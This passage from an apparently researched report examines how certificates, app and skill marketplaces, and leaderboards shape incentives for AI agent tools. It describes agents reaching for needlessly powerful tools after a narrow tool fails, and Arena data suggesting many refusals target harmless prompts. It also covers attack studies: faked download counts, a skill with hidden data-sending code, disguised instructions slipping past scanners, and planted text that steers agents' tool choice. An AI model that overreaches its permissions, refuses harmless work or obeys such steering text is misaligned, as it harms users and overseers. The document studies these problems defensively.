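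Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had a reason to think well of its data, but his other evidence does not depend on it. TRUSTe's own reports covered 3,416 complaints received since January 2003, and by Edelman's account none led to a required change, an on-site audit or a revocation. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and cited its public termination of Gratis Internet. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it.

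### The checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year, and its 2006 blog post called its processes rigorous. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to recertify members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If membership had stayed at its January 2006 level, the missed checks would be roughly one in eleven of those it had promised.

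The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company. It became for-profit in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive, Chris Babel, expressed regret that it had not met its own standards. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs.

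The TRUSTe case shows a weakness in any certificate that a firm must renew. A certifier saves money by skipping a check, and outsiders may not notice for years. The case does not show that the sites TRUSTe failed to recheck were bad.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Edelman compared two certifiers that differed in many ways, so the study can't show what would happen if the same certifier had different incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed how environmental auditors were chosen and paid, then measured what the auditors and the factories did.

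Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an audit each year. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that many auditors were not taking all the required measurements. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually were.

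The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
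- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the comparison group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new rules lowered this rate by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year also reported more honestly under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the reform worked merely by attracting more honest auditors.

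Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

This trial is the best causal evidence that a certifier's incentives affect what the certified firm does. It supports the fourth premise of the argument about scorecards, that producers adjust to how others judge them, and it shows that the adjustment can make a product safer. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who still needed the plant's business next year would have a reason to be lenient despite the repeat visits.

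Most software certificates lack two features of Gujarat's system. Plants had to submit an audit, so a dirty plant could not opt out. A bad report could lead the regulator to fine a plant or cut off its electricity. An agent tool that fails a voluntary check usually loses only the certificate, so honest certifiers might have less effect on its developer.

### SOC 2 reports and agent tools

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes as a security audit standard for service organisations. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as how it grants staff access to customer data and how it approves changes to its code. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The result is an auditor's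 opinion rather than a pass or fail grade, but suppliers often display it like a certificate.

The supplier hires and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. It also decides which of its systems the report covers. A company could have a clean SOC 2 report for its main product and publish a sales-database tool that the auditor never examined. Even if the report covered the tool, it might confirm that the company reviews access rights every quarter without showing whether the tool's token opens one database or all of them.

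Certificates for AI do not necessarily assess the tool itself. ISO 42001, an international standard for AI governance, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification can show that a company has a process for assessing risks, but a user would still have to inspect the tool's permissions separately.

These certificates can nevertheless raise a tool's ranking. Under its June 2026 rules, ToolBench gave remote servers some credit for compliance certificates. A large vendor with a SOC 2 report and an overly broad token could gain points that a lone developer with a narrow token would miss because they could not afford the report. That would be neglect, because the vendor would get the same credit whichever token it chose.

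Some firms now sell both audit preparation and the audit itself. Yespress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company whose software collects the evidence for a SOC 2 report and whose own accounting practice carries out the audit. Customers report finishing up to 60% faster than by the traditional route. Other accountants peer-review the accounting practice, which provides some outside control. But the company earns money both from helping clients get ready and from judging whether they are, so it could lose a software customer over a disappointing audit.

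Software can legitimately speed up an audit by copying a list of user accounts in seconds, while an employee might spend a morning taking screenshots. But a faster audit can also mean that someone skipped the testing, as low prices did in Gujarat. To find out which, researchers would need a second team, not hired by the supplier, to retest the same controls.

Some people in the industry already suspect the worse explanation. RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market for these reports to the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. RISCPoint is a rival with a commercial interest in the subject, so its warning is much weaker evidence than repeat measurements.

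### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators publish findings instead of awarding a badge, but their independence is also open to question because the company chooses whom to admit and what they may see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms of three of these arrangements are public in some detail.

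| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Length | Eleven weeks, for an assessment published in November | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may edit | It may redact any non-public information | It may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
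| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, and concludes that the pilot does not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the program much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

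Under another restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

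Giving evaluators wide access does not guarantee that the public sees much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. That may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would trust a certificate.

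METR has shown some willingness to disagree with its host, Anthropic, which had reported on the risks of using AI to automate its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have left out the second finding.

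Compared with the trial in Gujarat, these arrangements remove one source of pressure, payment by the company being evaluated, but leave others. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing and workspace. But nobody assigns evaluators to companies at random, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. One safeguard is that its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

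*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, but the trial in Gujarat independently supports the concern about who chooses and pays the auditor.

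### When a certificate is hard to fake

A certificate can separate careful firms from careless ones if careless firms find it much harder to get. Making it expensive for every firm is not enough, as the example of the fee showed.

A strict test discourages careless firms from applying. Suppose the certifier in the earlier example rejects nine in ten careless applicants and keeps their $1,000 fees. A careless firm then has a one in ten chance of getting the badge, so applying makes sense only if the badge is worth more than $10,000 to it. A careful firm always passes, so it will apply if the badge is worth more than $1,000 to it. Many careless firms would stay away, and the share of careless badge holders would fall below the 4% in the table.

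For some settings, faking the result takes almost as much work as fixing the problem. If a tester calls the sales-database tool without a key, the tool has to refuse that caller to pass. A developer could require keys on the day of the test and drop the requirement afterwards. Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, because they knew when the auditor was coming. A written statement that the tool requires keys is far easier to fake, since a careless developer can sign it as quickly as a careful one.

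Strict checks are also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it eventually stopped accepting new ones. It examined members of its other program, a reliability seal, less closely. That program had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. A certifier for agent tools would face the same choice between strict checks and wide coverage in a market with more than 20,000 servers, unless it could automate most of its tests.

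The certifier would also have to keep track of servers that change after it has checked them. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, the sales-database tool would lose its badge when the developer dropped the key requirement or replaced the narrow token with a broad one, provided that the certifier was still testing the tool and could see what the token allowed.

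## Popularity rankings in app stores and skill marketplaces

Popularity is one of the easiest things for a large marketplace to rank by, because the marketplace can count downloads for every tool, while a certifier can examine only some of them. Phone app stores have ranked apps this way for well over a decade, so there is more research on them than on marketplaces for agent tools.

### Whether rank changes what people install

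A good app sells well and so ranks high, even if no buyer looks at the ranking. To separate the effect of rank from the effect of quality, *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) related each day's list of the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's App Store to demand the next day. Carare estimated that buyers would pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank, a large premium in a market where many paid apps cost a dollar or two. The effect shrank quickly below the top few places but still mattered in the first half of the list.

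This is good evidence for the first premise, that rankings steer choices, but it is weaker than an experiment. A burst of publicity could raise both an app's rank today and its sales tomorrow, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model accounts for that.

Developers also respond to how easily buyers can find their apps. In early 2014 Google Play made games easier to find but left other apps as they were. *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry* compares the two groups and finds that the number of new games rose by 33% relative to other apps. Most of the extra games were niche products, and the quality of new entrants fell. This doesn't necessarily mean that developers took less care, because easier searching could have made it worthwhile to publish games that nobody would have found before. The comparison supports the fourth premise only in part, because developers responded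 to the change mainly by entering the market, and the comparison doesn't cover permissions.

### Popular apps and their permissions

Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan (2012), in *Is This App Safe?*, compared the permissions requested by Android apps, Facebook apps and Chrome extensions with their popularity and user ratings. On all three platforms, popular apps requested more permissions than average, and ratings were not a reliable guide to privacy risk.

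These results are what we would expect if ratings neglect permissions. People rate an app mostly on how well it works, so a developer gains nothing in the ratings by requesting less access. But the results may also reflect that popular apps do more. A messaging app has good reason to request the camera, microphone and contact list, while a torch app needs none of them. To show neglect, researchers would have to compare each app's permissions with what its functions need. The results also do not show a penalty for requesting less access, because nobody tested whether an app lost users or rank when it gave up a permission.

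Chia and colleagues also found that apps with names similar to popular ones requested more permissions than usual. This looks more like fraud than neglect, since a copycat can use another app's reputation to get access to people's data. The study dates from 2012, and excessive requests are less dangerous now because Android lets users refuse individual permissions while an app is running.

### Paid installs and unchecked labels

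Some developers pay people to install their apps. Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) studied this practice in *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*. Some campaigns paid only for an installation, while others also paid users to open an account, spend time in the app or buy something. The results suggested that such campaigns could improve an app's standing in the store and help its developer attract investors. Farooqi and colleagues also found that Google did little to enforce its rules against these campaigns.

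This is manipulation, but some of the buyers were ordinary companies rather than criminals. They wanted more users, and the study contains no evidence that they loosened their apps' security to get them.

Privacy labels can be inaccurate. Since late 2020 Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and the store displays their answers. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, opened 1,687 iPhone apps without interacting with them further and recorded what data they sent. At least 276 (16%) transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps send more data once someone uses them.

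A developer who knowingly files a false label is manipulating the store's display, but a developer who doesn't know what an advertising library sends would file the same label. The study therefore cannot show how much of the problem is deliberate. It does show that Apple was not checking the labels well enough to catch these errors.

Agent tools have a similar gap between what developers declare and what their code does. In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise the code and documentation of 10,240 MCP servers, then measured how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covered. About 13% of servers had a substantial mismatch, meaning the code and documentation agreed on less than 80% of functions. One server described as offering read-only access to GitHub contained a function that changes user information. The documentation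 of another server, for a stockbroker's service, did not mention that the server could place and cancel trades.

The figures by popularity are surprising. The last column in this table combines the study's two worst categories.

| GitHub stars | Servers | Full match | Substantial mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 7,858 | 53.5% | 13.6% |
| 10–99 | 1,874 | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| 100–999 | 404 | 44.1% | 9.4% |
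| 1,000–9,999 | 86 | 29.1% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 or more | 19 | 21.1% | 26.3% |

The worst mismatches, with less than 40% agreement, mostly became rarer as stars increased. But among the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars, about a quarter had a substantial mismatch, nearly twice the overall rate. Popular servers probably have more functions, which gives their developers more chances to leave something out of the description. Users therefore cannot take a high star count as a sign that the description is complete.

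### How much downloads count on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + vector match + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads)

The word match measures how well the words of a search fit the skill's text. For the vector match, a model turns the search and the skill's text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the score is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. This lets a search for "trip" find a skill about travel. Neither part measures security, so if a developer narrows a skill's access without changing its text, the score stays the same.

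The logarithm makes each further download worth less than the one before. With natural logarithms, the last term comes to:

| Downloads | Points from downloads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |
| 41,665 | 0.85 |

A random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills averaged 579 downloads each, and the first 579 downloads add 0.51 points. The most downloaded of the 100 skills that Saha and colleagues used in their experiments had 41,665 downloads, 72 times the average, but these earn it only 0.34 more points than 579 downloads would.

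Whether 0.34 points matter depends on the competing skills. If one skill fits the search much better than another, the text match can outweigh even a huge difference in downloads. If two email skills fit equally well, the one with more downloads will rank higher. Popularity may therefore decide the order in a crowded category, where many skills have similar descriptions.

Small changes to a skill's text can make up for a large difference in popularity. When Saha and colleagues added short snippets tailored to an OpenAI search model, the skills' vector match scores rose by 16.4% on average. For a skill with a starting score of 0.50, this would add 0.08 points, about as much as nearly tripling its downloads. The added text could be meaningless to a human reader, and it didn't make the skill do anything new.

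In their first test with the full formula, Saha and colleagues gave the altered skills the average number of downloads, and these skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a harder test on the 50 newest skills, the altered versions had no downloads. They won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, probably because the competing skills had picked up their first few downloads, and ten downloads count for more than the text change in the example above.

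### An inflated download count

In March 2026 the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could inflate a ClawHub skill's download count. ClawHub limited how often the same person's downloads counted, but it had left another way to increase the count unprotected. In *Hijacking trust*, Silverfort describes publishing a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then adding more than 20,000 false downloads within minutes. The skill rose to first place in its category.

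Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Hidden code in the skill sent each machine's user name and network domain to Silverfort. A criminal could have collected passwords instead. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub's developers fixed it in less than 24 hours.

The test shows that a fake count can help a harmful skill reach real users, but not how much of the skill's success came from the count. Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, and some people would have installed a plausible Outlook skill anyway. The 3,900 runs could also represent far fewer users, since one agent may run a skill many times. Silverfort sells security products and used the report to promote a plugin, although the quick fix confirms that the flaw was real.

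ClawHub's download count was manipulated, and people who relied on it installed code that few real users had tried. The fix blocked one way to inflate the count, but a developer could still mislead users by faking downloads another way.

### Malicious skills

Two audits suggest that about 1.9% of ClawHub skills are malicious. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues analysed 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and confirmed 76 as malicious. *ClawdPwned* reports 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub. The audits may have caught some of the same skills. One skill in the second audit collected users' full credit card details and made purchases on its own.

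Problems that scanners classed as critical were more common. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work on security tools at Snyk, found that 13.4% of skills had at least one. A critical finding, such as a download from an unknown site, is a warning sign, and most of the flagged skills were not confirmed as malicious.

The same scanners found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. At ClawHub's rate, we would expect about 13 skills to have them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 100 skills were both more popular and from another site, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not scan the rest of skills.sh, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to popularity. They also report that some malicious skills had significant download counts before being removed, and they warn users not to treat popularity as a proxy for security.

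Marketplaces scan new skills, but a scan protects users only if the marketplace acts on the result. Saha and colleagues built a local copy of a ClawHub-style scanner and gave it 94 skills that each contained one plainly malicious instruction. The scanner flagged all of them, about 68% as malicious and the rest as suspicious. A marketplace that blocks malicious skills but only warns about suspicious ones would have left almost a third available. When the researchers disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a block, depending on the disguise. These tests used a copy, and ClawHub's own checks may have changed since.

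None of this shows that rankings make ordinary developers less careful. The people behind the malicious skills intended harm from the start, and the ranking only helped them find victims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 malicious skills with the same pattern to a single party, so a few attackers can account for a large share of the problem. A marketplace can deal with them by protecting its counters, scanning uploads and banning accounts. These measures would not affect the developer of the sales-database tool, who means well but gives it too much access because the narrower version attracts fewer users.

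Most of the marketplace evidence concerns attackers, partly because they are easier to study. A stolen password is evidence of a crime, but researchers can't easily tell whether a developer left a permission broad on purpose or failed to narrow it.

### When an agent does the choosing

A person browsing a marketplace can look at download counts, read reviews and ask colleagues, but an agent chooses mainly from text, such as a tool's name, description and required inputs. The agent also makes a new choice for every task, so a tool that thousands of people have installed may still get few calls if agents pick a different one.

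Popularity can still influence an agent's choice of skill indirectly. When OpenClaw searches ClawHub for a skill, the results include a score based partly on downloads. Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, and the agent picked the researchers' own skill because it had the highest score. This is a single example, but it shows how a false download count can affect a choice that no person reviews.

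Descriptions have a large effect on which server a model chooses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, assembled ten groups of five MCP servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet a quality standard and left the other four unchanged. A language model then chose among the five for 100 requests per group. It picked the rewritten server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

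Wang and colleagues compared the 72% with the 20% of requests each server would have received if the model had chosen at random. They did not compare it with how often the model had picked the same server before the rewrite, so some of the gain may reflect which servers they happened to improve. The effect was still large in every group, and Glama has cited it to tool authors as a reason to care about descriptions.

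This kind of competition could make tools safer. The rewrites corrected false statements and listed side effects, such as changes to a user's files. If agents choose tools that document their side effects, developers have a reason to document them.

Agents also respond to unsupported claims. Saha and colleagues took 100 skills and added one sentence to a copy of each, calling the skill the best available, telling the agent to choose it, or claiming that it was well maintained or secure. Four models chose between the original and the copy in 2,000 trials each. They picked the copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

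The added sentence may not fully explain the result, because in the published examples the copy's name also ends in "-pro", which could make it look like an upgrade. The result still suggests that a developer can get more calls by claiming a tool is secure than by securing it, since making the claim takes seconds and the agent does not check it.

Newer attack studies report similar results. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the rate at which agents chose a target skill from 15.2% to 63.5% by coordinating its description with the wording of users' prompts. Human reviewers blocked this material in only 2.9% of their judgements. In *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), edits to a skill's listing got it both found and chosen in about 74% of tasks on average. These studies tested deliberate manipulation,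 but an honest company also benefits when agents choose its tool, and its marketing department might write something similar without thinking of it as an attack.

### List order and the names of inputs

Researchers have tested the first premise on agents by changing the order of listed tools. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models lists of two, three or five tools that could all do the job and varied one feature of the listing at a time. When the tools differed only in name, the models often chose whichever came first. *BiasBusters* (2025) also reports that some models favour certain positions in a list, while others favour particular tools regardless of position. Rewording the model's instructions changed which tools it favoured but did not remove the bias.

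So rank can affect which tool an agent uses even when the tools are equivalent. These experiments used short lists and measured tool calls rather than installations, but an agent that searches a marketplace chooses from a similar list of results.

The names and layout of a tool's inputs mattered even more than its description. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient input. When one tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, its share of the calls fell to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. With `receiver`, it kept between 35% and 51%. Li, Qiao and Gao suggest this happened because `recipient_id` sounds like an internal number, while the requests gave email addresses.

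This could penalise a safer design. Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from emailing company data to strangers. The tool could accept only the ID of a contact the user has approved, and the natural name for that input is `recipient_id`. If agents avoid the tool as strongly as they did in the experiment, most calls would go to a rival that sends mail to any address. Li, Qiao and Gao did not test tools with such a restriction, so this is a prediction.

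### Whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools

If agents preferred powerful tools, developers who followed least privilege would lose calls. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested for this preference in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three of which had more power than it needed. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

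Six of the eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool before trying all the narrower ones in more than 30% of scenarios, and three did so in less than 10%. But the first call to each narrower tool failed by design with a temporary error, and the models made most of these choices after such a failure. GPT-5.2, for example, started with a powerful tool five times, but switched to one 13 times after trying one narrower tool and 35 times after trying two.

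In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool.

| Model | As its first choice | Before trying every narrower tool | At any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
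| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Half of the tools were too powerful, so a model choosing at random would have started with one 50% of the time. All eight models started with one much less often. They seem to avoid powerful tools at first and turn to them after a failure. The test exaggerates this pattern because the powerful tools never failed. A second call to any narrower tool would have worked, yet five of the eight models used a powerful one in most scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrower tool once and then reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

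Models' first choices looked much worse in another benchmark, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on picking a skill from a library of 20 for email, online shopping or file management. The models failed to pick an adequately restricted skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, mostly because they chose a broader one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never started with a powerful tool in the other test, failed in 40.3% of cases.

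The wording of the tool descriptions probably explains much of this difference. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, descriptions of powerful tools often mention bypassing checks or using master credentials, which makes the danger obvious. *FORTIS* describes its broader skills in ordinary terms, and these skills often need fewer inputs. Agents may therefore avoid tools that sound dangerous but readily choose ones that are merely broader than necessary.

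*FORTIS* also tested which tools the models used after receiving a skill. When a broader tool looked quicker or simpler than a series of narrow steps, the failure rate reached 92%. This test is harsh because it counts any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, even one with no extra power. The broader options were also designed to be attractive, so the failure rates don't measure how often agents overreach in everyday use.

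These results are the best evidence that marketplaces for agent tools could penalise least privilege. The developer of the sales-database tool could offer one tool that runs any query, or separate tools that each read one kind of record and require a customer number. The separate tools are safer, but an agent may choose the single tool because it can do everything in one call. A developer who watches the usage figures would then have a reason to merge the separate tools and to describe the combined tool as mildly as possible.

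Login requirements could add to the pressure, because an agent that gets an error from a tool requiring sign-in might switch to one that needs no login. The benchmarks used temporary faults unrelated to permissions, so researchers would have to test login errors separately. Neither benchmark measured what developers do. The results show that broader tools may be rewarded, but showing that developers have responded would require data on real calls and later code changes.

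### Showing agents how powerful a tool is

An agent can hardly choose the less powerful tool if the listing doesn't show which one that is. Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool description with the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, using a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4% without the labels.

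With most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the model had tried each of the three narrower ones once. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry before switching tools. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the tasks without any powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege label with the tool's typical response time. This did not reduce the early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, and clearly increased it in two. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because the model less often gave up without calling any tool. A marketplace that shows agents each tool's speed, but not what it can access, may therefore make their choices worse.

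The labels can help even when some are wrong. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But developers who write their own labels and want more calls would have a reason to understate the cost every time, and Parkinson and colleagues did not test how agents would respond to consistently understated costs.

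## Leaderboards for models and agents

Developers often use a leaderboard to choose the model for an agent, and that choice partly determines how readily the agent uses powerful tools. Leaderboards measure different things. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, records which of two answers a person prefers. Agent benchmarks record whether an agent finished a task. Company indices grade AI companies, largely on documents the companies publish themselves.

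### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If R is a model's rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

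1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, excluding ties. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

The visitor judges only the answers on the screen. If one of them explains how to break into someone else's email account, that person can't vote on it.

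### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined how voters treat refusals in 49,938 comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the answers, with 88% accuracy on a test set. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it lacks the ability or the information, such as when it can't look up today's gold price. A disclaimer mentions similar concerns but still attempts the task.

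| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and wording of their answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

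The effect on a model's rating is much smaller because refusals are rare. If a tie counts as half a win, Pasch's estimates imply that refusing 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds lowers an otherwise average model's rating by about 6 points. Refusing 10% would lower it by about 24 points, which could move the model down several places where ratings are close.

### Whether voters punish caution or over-refusal

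A low win rate for refusals could be fair. A model that refuses to tell a harmless joke has failed its user, and a leaderboard that didn't penalize this would be less useful.

Pasch checked the refused prompts with OpenAI's moderation software, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The software left 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal unflagged. Many of these were light-hearted or ambiguous requests, such as how to cheat in a video game. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Given these rates and the number of prompts in each group, unflagged prompts accounted for about three-quarters of the total loss from ethical refusals, so most of that loss may reflect over-refusal.

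The remaining quarter is more worrying because even on flagged prompts, refusals lost 43% of the time, nearly four times as often as they won. The voter is the person whose request the model refused, so a model can lose votes for protecting someone else. The split is approximate, because the software can flag prompts that would have been harmless to answer and miss dangerous ones.

The wording of a refusal matters too. Longer ethical refusals did better, and an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by only 7 points. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. The model's response style explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. A developer could gain votes by replacing refusals with cautious partial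 answers. This would help users with innocent questions, but even a partial answer to a dangerous question may be too much.

Pasch's comparison can't fully separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt that caused it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, separated them better by using the randomness in how models answer. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, the rate was clearly lower after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Refusals can therefore drive users away, but the size of the effect depends on the model and its users.

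A company whose models refuse more often than its rivals' may also lose market share. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to analyze how people choose between models. They found that stricter rules at proprietary developers let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every developer to follow the same rules would remove the stricter companies' disadvantage but could make the market more concentrated.

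These studies measure how users respond to refusals. They don't show that any developer made a model refuse less in order to rise on a leaderboard.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

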